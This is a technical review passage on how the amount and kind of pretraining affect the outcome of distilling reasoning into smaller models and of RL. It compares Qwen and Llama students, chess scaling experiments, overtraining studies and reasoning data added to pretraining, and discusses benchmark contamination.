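| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.9 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.6 × 10^23 | 19.1 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 × 10^23 | 20.1 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 × 10^23 | 17.5 | 29.2 | 30.3 |

The last three models took nearly the same compute to pretrain and scored within 3 points of each other before fine-tuning. After training on long traces, both Qwen students scored at least 15 points higher than the Llama student. The amount of pretraining compute therefore doesn't explain why the Qwen bases were better starting points, and the tests before fine-tuning barely revealed that they were.

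Training on long reasoning traces helped the larger Qwen models but hurt the smallest. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 6 points lower after training on long traces than after training on short ones, even though Alibaba had pretrained it on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-4B-Base. Pretraining a small model on a very large amount of text therefore doesn't guarantee that it will benefit from long traces.

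The comparison with Llama has two weaknesses. First, the teacher belonged to the Qwen3 family, so its style may have suited the Qwen students better. Yu and colleagues also tried a Google model as a teacher, but only with Qwen3 students. Second, they used Meta's Instruct version of Llama, while the other students were base models.

The scores before fine-tuning probably understate what some of the base models can do. On GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25 percent, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 14.4 and Qwen3-4B-Base 16.2. Models that score below chance are probably failing to give answers that the grading program can read. Some of the gain from fine-tuning must therefore come from learning the expected answer format, which is at least part of what Yang means.

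Much larger fine-tuning sets seem to narrow the gap between Qwen and Llama students. Luo and colleagues used 6,000 problems and found a difference of 31 points on a standard mathematics test. Yu and colleagues used at most 24,000 traces in their long-trace runs and found a difference of 21 points on MATH. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, and its two students of similar size were 4 points apart on MATH-500.

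Scores above 90 leave little room for a gap, but the gap also narrows on AIME, from 12 points in the runs by Yu and colleagues to 5 in DeepSeek's. The two studies used different teachers, and R1 is far stronger than Qwen3-4B. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer can partly make up for a worse base with more and better traces. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that this would add little to the total.

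These results don't show how far pretraining compute can be reduced. Apart from the older Qwen1.5 model, the students discussed so far came from bases whose developers reported 15 to 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The smallest base DeepSeek used was pretrained with the least compute, and its student still solved 29 percent of AIME problems. A base with a tenth of that compute might do nearly as well or fail completely, and results from models with far more compute can't settle which.

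Comparing Qwen3 students with Qwen2.5 students can't separate the number of tokens from their content either, since Alibaba changed both between the two families.

### Counting problems solved at least once

A student can score higher than its base because it solves new kinds of problems, or because it more reliably solves problems its base solved only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If distillation only made the base more reliable, the student's pass@k should be no higher than its base's when k is large.

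Yu and colleagues report both measures for students trained on the short correct traces, using 16 attempts at each problem.

| Starting model | Average single attempt, before and after | pass@16, before and after | pass@16 after training with the alternative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9, 26.5 | 50.5, 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1, 42.8 | 62.8, 69.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1, 39.2 | 56.3, 68.1 | 61.0 |
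| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5, 29.2 | 49.3, 60.7 | 61.7 |

The starting models could already do much more than their single-attempt scores suggest. Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 6.9 percent of the problems right on average, but it reached the right answer to half of the problems at least once in 16 tries. After fine-tuning, its single-attempt score was still far below 50 percent. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the model more reliably reaching answers it could already reach, as expected from Yang's argument.

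But pass@16 also rose, by 7 to 12 points, so the students solved some problems that their starting models had missed in all 16 attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will usually fail all 16, though, so the gap might disappear with hundreds of attempts. A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning, although lucky guesses are rare on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

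The last column of the table comes from students that Yu and colleagues trained on the same traces with a different loss. For a token with probability p, the alternative replaces the usual −log p with simply −p. Differentiating each with respect to p gives

d(−log p)/dp = −1/p and d(−p)/dp = −1

so at a token with a probability of 0.01, the usual loss pushes 100 times as hard as the alternative. The alternative mostly strengthens what the student already finds likely, and does little to teach it tokens that it finds surprising.

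With short traces, the alternative loss raised single-attempt scores slightly more than the usual loss did. It left pass@16 unchanged for Qwen3-4B-Base, as one would expect if the student had only become more reliable. But it raised pass@16 by 12 points for Llama, so the pattern isn't consistent.

Long traces gave a clearer result. Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.4 after training on them with the usual loss and 17.0 with the alternative, which is below its score before fine-tuning. With the alternative, its answers also averaged about 29,000 tokens, roughly twice as long as with the usual loss, as if it had not learned when to stop. Yu and colleagues argue that the surprising tokens in a long trace include those where the reasoning backtracks or switches approach.

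If the researchers are right, long traces work because they teach the student steps it would rarely have taken by itself, so distillation does more than bring out behavior the student already had. But the researchers didn't tune the training settings separately for each loss, so poor settings may account for some of the collapse.

RL should have more trouble than distillation in going beyond what the base model can already do. If the model never solves a problem, RL has no success to reinforce, whereas a teacher can supply a trace that the student would never have produced. DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B fits this. The RL model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, and the distilled student scored 72.6.

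DeepSeek also took a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem. The RL model then got 60.0 percent right and the distilled student 83.3 percent, so the student's advantage doesn't come just from steadier answers. But a majority vote doesn't count correct answers that appear only a few times, as pass@64 would, so the RL model may have been able to solve more than 60.0 percent of the problems.

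### Benchmark problems in the pretraining text

Comparisons between base models are also fair only if none of them were pretrained on the test problems. Competition problems and their solutions circulate online, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 months after the AIME 2024 exam and years after the problems in MATH-500 became public. If its pretraining text included these problems and solutions, some of the ability that fine-tuning seems to uncover would be memory of particular solutions. Memorization can especially inflate pass@k, because a model needs to recall an answer only once in k attempts.

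DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of its own training data. It removed any pretraining text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or solution, including about six million mathematical texts. For fine-tuning, it took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the filter misses paraphrased problems, so tests published before 2024 may still be contaminated. The filter also had no effect on the Qwen and Llama base models, which other companies had already pretrained.

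Exams written after a base model's release offer a better check for memorised answers. DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. DeepSeek chose this model because it predates OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data should not include any reasoning traces. The resulting model scored 22.3 on AIME 2024 and 18.1 on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 and 4.6. The improvement was almost as large on AIME 2025, which didn't exist when Alibaba released the base model, so memorised answers can't explain it. However, this improvement came from RL, not distillation.

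Du and colleagues' results for distilled students include problems from 2025. Ye and colleagues also tested their student on a 2024 Chinese school competition, in a language that didn't appear in their fine-tuning problems. The student's score rose from 27.3 to 75.4.

The newest test is AIME 2026, which took place after the release of all four models in Yu and colleagues' tables. Fine-tuning on correct traces raised their average score from 1.3 to 5.5 on this exam, compared with 2.9 to 8.0 on AIME 2024. The lower scores could reflect a harder exam or less contamination, but the gain was still 4.2 points, compared with 5.1 on AIME 2024. Yu and colleagues report only the average over the four students, so it's unclear whether Qwen's lead over Llama, which contamination could inflate, holds on problems that neither family had seen.

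## Experiments that change the amount of pretraining

To measure how much pretraining a student needs, researchers have to take base models pretrained on different numbers of tokens, give them all the same later training, and compare the results. Doing this at the scale of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 would cost too much, so they use small models, simple tasks or both. In most of these experiments, more pretraining gives a better model after fine-tuning, but the gains shrink as the token count grows. None of the researchers used traces from a strong reasoning model, so the results are only indirect evidence about distillation.

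### Chess models with a thousandfold range of compute

The most systematic of these experiments is in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained no English. Each move takes four tokens, from a vocabulary of 81. The pretraining runs used between 6.5 × 10^16 and 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, on roughly 200 million to 52 billion tokens.

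Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 chess puzzles with reasoning traces. Each trace is a series of possible continuations of the game, followed by the one that a checking program, such as a chess engine, rates best. The same 200-million-parameter model generated the continuations for every student, so the "teacher" was smaller than some of its students. In the last stage, RL rewarded a model only if it played every move of the solution correctly. Shen and colleagues took 36 pretrained models in four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, through all three stages.

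At any given size, models with more pretraining scored higher after fine-tuning across the whole range of compute. The traces helped less than they do in DeepSeek's students. Models trained on traces solved fewer puzzles at the first attempt than models trained only on the answers, although the larger trace-trained models were more likely to find the solution at least once in 16 attempts.

Pretraining loss, the average penalty per token on games the model had not seen, was a good predictor of the final score. The rank correlation between loss and score, which has a size of 1 when the two orderings match perfectly, was 0.92 after fine-tuning alone, 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute, and 0.99 at a high level. A fitted curve accounts for 70 percent of the variation in scores after fine-tuning alone, compared with 98 percent after 10^20 FLOP of RL.

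Shen and colleagues combined these results into one formula. With N for parameters and D for pretraining tokens, as before, it is

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, L is its pretraining loss, and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference level, which they set at 10^20 FLOP. At that level the bracket is zero, so f(L) is simply the score after 10^20 FLOP of RL. The fitted version is

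f(L) = 0.031 + 130 e^(−12.85 L)

A fall in loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises this predicted score from 14 to 24 percent. For models that had only been fine-tuned, the same fall raises the predicted score from 6 to 10 percent.

The other term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and, about half as strongly, with the logarithm of model size. Ten times as many pretraining tokens add roughly 1.7 percentage points to g. More pretraining therefore gives a model a better starting point for RL and makes it improve faster.

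To use the formula for a model that nobody has trained yet, one also has to predict its loss. Shen and colleagues use a standard form for this:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The last term shrinks as the token count grows, but each doubling removes less loss than the one before. They found β ≈ 0.68 in chess, while the usual estimate for language is about 0.28. Ten times as many tokens would remove 79 percent of the last term in chess but only 48 percent in language, so their chess results probably overstate how quickly extra text helps an ordinary language model.

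The formula predicts well within the range of the data. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from its size and token count, the typical error was 2 percentage points. The error rose to about 5 points when they left out every run of the largest size and extrapolated from the smaller ones. They warn that the straight-line relationship between score and the logarithm of RL compute is only a local approximation, because scores must eventually level off.

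They used the formula to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For small budgets, nearly everything should go to pretraining, because a weak model gains little from RL. For larger budgets, the best share for RL rises from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. Pretraining still gets most of the compute, even in a setting where RL works well.

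### A similar test in mathematics

Chess suits this kind of experiment because a program can check every move, but a chess model needs no knowledge of language or the world. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a smaller version of the experiment on text. They pretrained a model with 1.48 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70 percent of them from a mathematical corpus, and saved 14 checkpoints (copies of the model partway through training) from 10 billion tokens onwards. They then trained each checkpoint on another 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP for the first checkpoint and 1.8 × 10^21 for the last, including the extra 5 billion tokens.

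All 14 models went through the same fine-tuning, one pass over 859,490 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, and then up to 3,000 steps of RL. As in chess, checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster during it, both on problems like those in the RL training and on the standard test sets. Shen and colleagues present this as a qualitative case study and plot fitted trends without tabulating the scores, so the study is better evidence that more pretraining helps than of how good the models became.

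The fine-tuning is also quite different from reasoning distillation. The NuminaMath solutions average about 535 tokens, a tenth of the length of DeepSeek's examples, and Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions from the same family of datasets made it worse. The experiment can't show whether a model distilled from R1 would need more pretraining to follow much longer traces, or less because the traces spell out more of the work.

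Still, the last checkpoint, at 200 billion tokens, took only about 1/95 of the pretraining compute of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model of the same size. Shen and colleagues found that RL improved the model faster at each successive checkpoint up to that one, and their curve shows no sign that further pretraining would stop helping.

### Where extra tokens stop helping much

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, found that more pretraining stopped helping much sooner. They trained more than 100 models from scratch, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, on 10 billion to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages. For the main comparison, they then trained each model on another 50 billion tokens, including 42 billion of mathematics, before fine-tuning it on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. They also trained some models with RL.

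The 1B model improved quickly at first, then more slowly. By majority vote over 16 attempts, it got about 8 percent of mathematics problems right with 20 billion tokens of general text, 14 percent with 80 billion, and 16 percent with 320 billion. The table gives scores for a single attempt, averaged over grade-school and competition problems. Its compute column includes the extra 50 billion tokens.

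| Model | General text (billions of tokens) | Pretraining FLOP | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80 | 7.8 × 10^20 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 1B | 160 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| 1B | 320 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| 4B | 80 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 4B | 160 | 5.0 × 10^21 | 22.0 | 27.8 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the benefit of general text saturates at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. If the same ratio held for a model with 8 billion parameters, the gains would fade at 0.6 to 1.3 trillion tokens, or 3 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Llama 3.1 8B used at least 12 times as much. However, this estimate extrapolates a long way from a 1B model, and the fine-tuning data was ordinary solutions. A student trained on better traces might benefit from a better base model.

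Adding a stage of mathematical text improved the 1B model's score on grade-school problems much more than any increase in general text did. With 160 billion tokens of general text, the model scored 6 percent after fine-tuning if it skipped the mathematical stage and 21 percent if it had the full 50 billion extra tokens.

A trade-off between quantity and content also complicates an ablation (a side experiment that changes one setting) in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues trained the same mixture-of-experts model on 125 billion tokens and again on 1 trillion. The model's dimensions imply a little over a billion active parameters, so compute rose from roughly 10^21 to 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

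| Test | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 27.9 | 53.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 42.6 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 31.8 | 36.3 |
| GSM-Plus (harder variants of GSM8K) | 18.8 | 21.4 |

When Nakamura and colleagues pretrained on eight times as much text, the score for general knowledge nearly doubled, but the GSM8K score rose by less than 5 points. They attribute the small gain to a shortage of mathematical text, which led them to fill most of the longer run with web pages. Mathematics made up about 26 percent of the shorter run and 7 percent of the longer one, so the amount of mathematics only about doubled. The small gain is therefore not good evidence that more pretraining hardly helps reasoning.

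Nakamura and colleagues also tested these models without fine-tuning, using a few solved examples in the prompt. Few-shot scores can understate a base model's knowledge, as the below-chance Qwen3 scores on GPQA Diamond suggest. The ablation is good evidence that training on ordinary web text is an inefficient way to improve mathematical ability, but weak evidence about the effect of a trillion well-chosen tokens.

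Nakamura and colleagues' main experiments cast doubt on pretraining loss as a general measure of a base model. They kept the data fixed at 125 billion tokens and added more experts, the parts of the network that a mixture-of-experts model chooses from for each token. Loss kept falling and general knowledge kept improving, but beyond a certain number of experts, GSM8K scores got worse. Neither RL nor a majority vote over 128 attempts removed the decline. Shen and colleagues' link between loss and final score comes from ordinary dense models of very similar design, so it may not hold between models built differently.

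### Harm from very long pretraining

More pretraining could even make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and trained each one to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on several standard tests. On the standard tests, it did no better than a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

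Springer and colleagues explain this by models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. They pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first the base model improves faster than the damage grows, so extra pretraining tokens still help. Later the damage grows faster, and the fine-tuned model gets worse.

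They also prove a version of this for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns features of its data one by one from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If the network has width d and noise of variance γ² then disturbs its parameters, the new feature also adds a loss of at least 2dγ²σ. The net change is therefore at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

which is positive once σ falls below 2dγ². From then on, learning another feature leaves the disturbed network worse off than if training had stopped earlier.

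A developer can limit the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, though the model may then learn less of the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small model, the damage after fine-tuning on GSM8K appeared only on general web text. Longer pretraining didn't worsen the models' loss on held-out mathematics problems. A developer who wants a student model for mathematics might therefore lose some general ability but little mathematical ability.

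Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in their OLMo-1B result. Their checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell gradually, so the later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in tokens. Qi and colleagues show how much this can matter. They compared a 1B model trained on 40 billion tokens from start to finish with a copy taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run. After the same fine-tuning, the complete run solved 18 percent of the easiest competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the copy solved 9 percent. This bias should have hurt Springer and colleagues' earlier checkpoints, which nevertheless did better. But a lower learning rate late in the run may also leave a model easier to disturb, so it isn't clear whether the OLMo comparison overstates or understates the earlier checkpoints' advantage. The small models don't have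 this problem, because each completed its own schedule.

Qi and colleagues found partial evidence of the harm in their own models, all of which had complete schedules. On tests outside mathematics, such as code and logic, their 1B model's pass@16 after RL fell from 65.3 with 80 billion pretraining tokens to 62.6 with 320 billion, while its mathematics scores rose. Shen and colleagues reply that gains can level off without any conflict between the stages. If the final score depends on pretraining loss, and loss falls more and more slowly as tokens are added, then the score must also improve more and more slowly. This explains the plateau in Qi and colleagues' results, but not the decline outside mathematics.

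Model size seems to matter as well. Springer and colleagues saw no harm in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B deteriorated at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had more than 12,000 tokens per parameter. A version with less pretraining might have made a better student for DeepSeek, but distillation still worked. The finding suggests that the last few trillion tokens of a small commercial model's pretraining may contribute little to later training, which is mildly encouraging for a project short of compute.

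### Why a better base helps RL more than imitation

One explanation of why pretraining helps is that it improves coverage, the probability that a model gives to good answers before later training begins. Shen and colleagues attribute this theory to Fan Chen and others, who argue in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that coverage determines whether later training can succeed. Chen and colleagues also prove that training a model to predict the next token improves coverage as a side effect.

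The RL method in the chess experiments shows why this matters. For each puzzle the model makes eight attempts, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, none is above average and the puzzle teaches the model nothing about what works. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^8

which is 57 percent for p = 0.1, 8 percent for p = 0.01 and 0.08 percent for p = 0.0001. A base model that finds the answer once in 10,000 attempts would need about a hundred times as many puzzles to get as many useful examples as one that finds it once in 100.

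Imitation doesn't depend on coverage in the same way, because the teacher supplies the correct trace. Coverage probably still matters when the fine-tuning set is small. A thousand traces can contain only a few of the steps the student will need, and it must already assign fairly high probability to the rest. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples can include many more of those steps.

The chess results fit this distinction. Pretraining loss predicted scores much more closely after RL than after imitation alone, as expected if RL relies more on the base model. Among models that had only been fine-tuned, loss also predicted pass@16, which is close to a direct measure of coverage, better than it predicted the single-attempt score. But Shen and colleagues report that they failed to apply an intended adjustment for long inputs during fine-tuning. Fixing this helped the smaller models most, so the mistake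 may instead explain some of the scatter in the scores before RL.

On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95 percent probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning on traces spread the probability over many moves, with the right one still low, and RL then raised the right move to the top. RL did this fairly often across the hard puzzles, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Imitating a good teacher avoids strengthening wrong moves, at least on the problems in the training set.

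If coverage matters mainly for RL, a project that distils from a strong teacher might manage with a weaker base than one that relies on RL. This is an inference from the mechanism. None of these experiments tested it by applying both RL and distillation from a strong teacher to the same undertrained bases.

### Threshold or smooth gain

If distillation failed completely below some amount of pretraining, a compute limit set just under that amount would stop it. But if ability declined gradually as pretraining decreased, a project with less compute would still get a model, though a somewhat worse one.

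Shen and colleagues' results favour a gradual change. Their formula has no jump and fits the runs closely. However, a smooth curve can still look like a threshold on a graph. On their fitted curve, reducing the loss from 0.7 to 0.6 adds 4 points to the score, while reducing it from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 15. Someone who tested only models with losses of 0.7 and 0.6 could easily conclude that pretraining wasn't helping.

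Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it completes six steps in a row 26 percent of the time. Raising that probability to 0.9 roughly doubles the success rate, to 53 percent, and the effect is stronger for longer problems. Scores on a hard exam may therefore rise suddenly while scores on an easier test rise steadily.

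The 4B model in *EvoLM* comes closest to showing a real threshold. With 80 billion tokens of pretraining, it did slightly worse than the 1B model trained on the same text, and with 160 billion its score after fine-tuning nearly doubled. Qi and colleagues say that extra size helps only once pretraining reaches saturation. But 160 billion tokens is 40 per parameter for this model, half the lower end of their saturation range. Larger models also normally learn more than smaller ones from the same text, so the low score at 80 billion looks odd. A poorly tuned run could explain it, and two points are too few to tell a jump from a bad measurement.

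All of this evidence comes from models well below the ones DeepSeek used. The largest pretraining run by any of the groups was Nakamura and colleagues' trillion-token run, which used roughly a twentieth of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's smallest base model. Springer and colleagues used public 7B checkpoints with nearly as much pretraining compute as that base model, but fine-tuned them to follow instructions and discuss images. A threshold could lie between the compute of these models and that of DeepSeek's, or appear only with long traces or on harder problems than those used to test these models.

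The results also differ greatly. Qi and colleagues' 4B model with 160 billion tokens of general text solved 28 percent of its mathematics problems after RL. About half of those problems were at grade-school level, if the two test sets are counted equally. DeepSeek's smallest student has less than half as many parameters and solved 84 percent of MATH-500. Its base model had about 34 times as much pretraining compute and was trained on a trillion tokens of mathematics, and its teacher was R1. Experiments that change only the number of tokens can't show how much each of these advantages contributed.

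## Experiments that change the content of pretraining

Shen and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text, but changing the kind of text can also have a large effect. In an experiment at NVIDIA, replacing a fifth of the ordinary text with worked reasoning raised an 8B model's final AIME 2024 score from 12 to 45 percent, with no extra pretraining compute. DeepSeek's student built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 percent, but its base took 15 times as much pretraining compute as NVIDIA's model. This comparison overstates the compute saved, because stronger models wrote much of the added text.

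### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four models from scratch on one trillion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, each model required 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. They used 512 H100s, which would finish one run in about three days at 40 percent utilisation.

The plain model read only general text, a mixture of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, the researchers replaced 20 percent of this text, or about 200 billion tokens, with problems and worked answers from two datasets:

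- The broad set has 336 billion tokens on mathematics, code, science and general reasoning. Its answers are short, averaging about 550 tokens, and vary in quality.
- The long-trace set has 1.2 million examples written by strong teacher models. They average more than 10,000 tokens, so the whole set comes to roughly 12 billion.

One model was trained on the broad set, one on the long traces, and one on both. Filling 200 billion tokens with long traces alone would have required repeating each trace about 16 times.

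They then fine-tuned all four models on the long-trace set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, but the first column of scores is for the base models, whose prompts included four solved examples.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | MATH-500, base model | MATH-500, fine-tuned | AIME 2024, fine-tuned | AIME 2025, fine-tuned | GPQA Diamond, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
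| None | 34.6 | 69.9 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 15.9 |
| Long traces | 40.0 | 79.1 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 8.5 |
| Broad set | 68.4 | 87.5 | 35.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Both sets | 59.6 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 33.1 | 32.2 |

The broad set helped far more than the long traces did, perhaps because it covers more subjects and needed no repetition. Adding the long traces to the broad set made no difference to the base model's average over all tests, but after fine-tuning, the model trained on both was about 4 points ahead of the one trained on only the broad set. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect of high-quality data.

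They also trained the plain model and the model with both sets with RL. Afterward, the plain model scored 12.3 on AIME 2024 and 72.1 on MATH-500, and the model with both sets scored 45.2 and 87.1.

On the eight tests that Akter and colleagues used both before and after RL, the average advantage from early reasoning data was 20.8 points before RL and 18.7 after it. This doesn't quite support their claim that the advantage widens at every stage of later training. RL hardly changed the stronger model's average. Almost the whole difference was there after supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment is directly relevant to distillation.

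### Whether more fine-tuning could close the gap

The paper's central claim is that later fine-tuning cannot fully make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining. To test this, the researchers gave the plain model twice as much fine-tuning data. Its average score over mathematics, science, code and instruction following rose from 26.6 to 34.0. The weakest of the other models, the one pretrained with long traces, scored 37.3 with the normal amount of fine-tuning data.

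The starting figure of 26.6 seems to be an average over several fine-tuning sets, so it is probably not a like-for-like baseline. The matching figure for the other three models equals the mean of their scores on three different sets. When the researchers fine-tuned the plain model on the long traces alone, it scored 29.9, so doubling the data probably added about 4 points, not 7.

The remaining gap of 3.3 points also comes mostly from code, where the plain model scored 14.6 and the long-trace model 24.8. In mathematics the plain model was only 2.5 points behind, and in science it was slightly ahead. If another doubling added 4 points, the plain model would overtake the long-trace model but still be about 13 points behind the model with both sets, which scored 51.0.

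The comparison also gives the models unequal amounts of reasoning data. The normal fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or roughly 48 billion tokens if they were all long traces. Doubling that gives the plain model about 96 billion tokens, while the others had about 200 billion in pretraining and 48 billion in fine-tuning. Although Akter and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed budget of reasoning data between the two stages, this test doesn't hold the budget fixed. It shows that a moderate amount of extra fine-tuning was not enough, but not that the plain model would have learned less from the same 250 billion tokens if they had all come in fine-tuning.

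Some of the plain model's low scores may reflect unfinished or unreadable answers more than weak reasoning, as with the Qwen3 base models. Its 15.9 on GPQA Diamond is below chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 61.7 after pretraining, 52.1 after fine-tuning and 41.1 after RL. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain a drop that large, though the test conditions changed between stages.

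AIME 2024 may exaggerate the benefit of the reasoning data. After RL, the gap between the two models was 33 points on that exam but only 18 on AIME 2025. The model trained without the reasoning data scored higher on the newer exam than on the older one, while the model trained with it scored lower. With so few problems, this could be chance, or the reasoning datasets of 2025 may have included solutions to the 2024 exam.

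The choice of fine-tuning data mattered as much as the pretraining. The three reasoning-pretrained models averaged 32.3 in mathematics after Akter and colleagues fine-tuned them on the broad set, while the plain model scored 42.8 after fine-tuning on long traces. The model pretrained on the broad set averaged 28.4 in mathematics when fine-tuned on that whole set, and 61.0 when fine-tuned only on its answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2 percent of the set. A developer who fine-tunes on short, uneven answers gets little benefit from 200 billion tokens of reasoning in pretraining.

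In part, the experiment moves distillation into pretraining. Teacher models wrote the long traces, and the broad set is the kind of question-and-answer data that developers now largely generate with models too. If a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters wrote 200 billion tokens, that alone would take

2 × 37 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

or almost a third of the compute for pretraining the student, not counting the teacher's own training.

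### Comparison with DeepSeek's Llama student

The plain model is the closest available test of distilling into an 8B base with much less pretraining than Llama 3.1 8B. It scored only 8.1 on AIME 2024 before RL, despite being fine-tuned on about five times as many tokens as DeepSeek's students. A model of the same size and compute, with both reasoning sets included in pretraining, came close to the Llama student.

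| | Model with both reasoning sets | DeepSeek's Llama 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining FLOP | 4.8 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Reasoning data added to pretraining | about 200 billion tokens | none by DeepSeek |
| Fine-tuning tokens | about 48 billion | about 10 billion |
| RL | yes | no |
| AIME 2024 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| MATH-500 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.7 | 49.0 |

In mathematics, the model pretrained with less compute scored 5 points lower on AIME and 2 points lower on MATH-500. Its total compute, including fine-tuning and generating the reasoning data, was about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain Llama.

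The gap on GPQA Diamond is much larger, at 17 points. Scientific knowledge may depend more on how much text a model was trained on, as general knowledge did in Nakamura and colleagues' longer run.

The two recipes differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much pretraining compute a change in content can replace. They used different teachers, fine-tuning problems and architectures. NVIDIA's model replaces some attention layers with Mamba 2 layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text. Meta also put a good deal of mathematics into Llama's pretraining. But the comparison does show that an 8B model can do well on competition mathematics with less than 7 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining.

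### Why Llama lags behind Qwen under RL

Researchers have also changed what a base model is trained on after its main pretraining, usually to explain why RL improves Llama models so little when it improves Qwen models of the same size a lot.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar low level, but after 250 steps of RL, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

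Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before RL began, Qwen showed all four more often. It also showed them more often than Llama 3.1 70B, which took about 20 times as much compute to pretrain. The larger model and training run had not made the behaviors more common, so the difference probably came from the pretraining data.

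They then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed backtracking and the other habits Llama lacked. After this, Llama matched Qwen under RL. It did equally well when every solution was wrong but still showed the habits. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left it at 30 to 35 percent, so longer output alone was not enough.

Those traces were all about Countdown, so the researchers repeated the experiment with general mathematical text. They selected web documents that showed the four habits, used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. For a control set, they rewrote documents without the habits in the same format. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, which is about a millionth of Llama 3.2 3B's pretraining data if it was pretrained on 9 trillion tokens,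 as the 1B version was. After RL, the model trained on the selected documents reached Qwen's level, while the model trained on the control set improved little.

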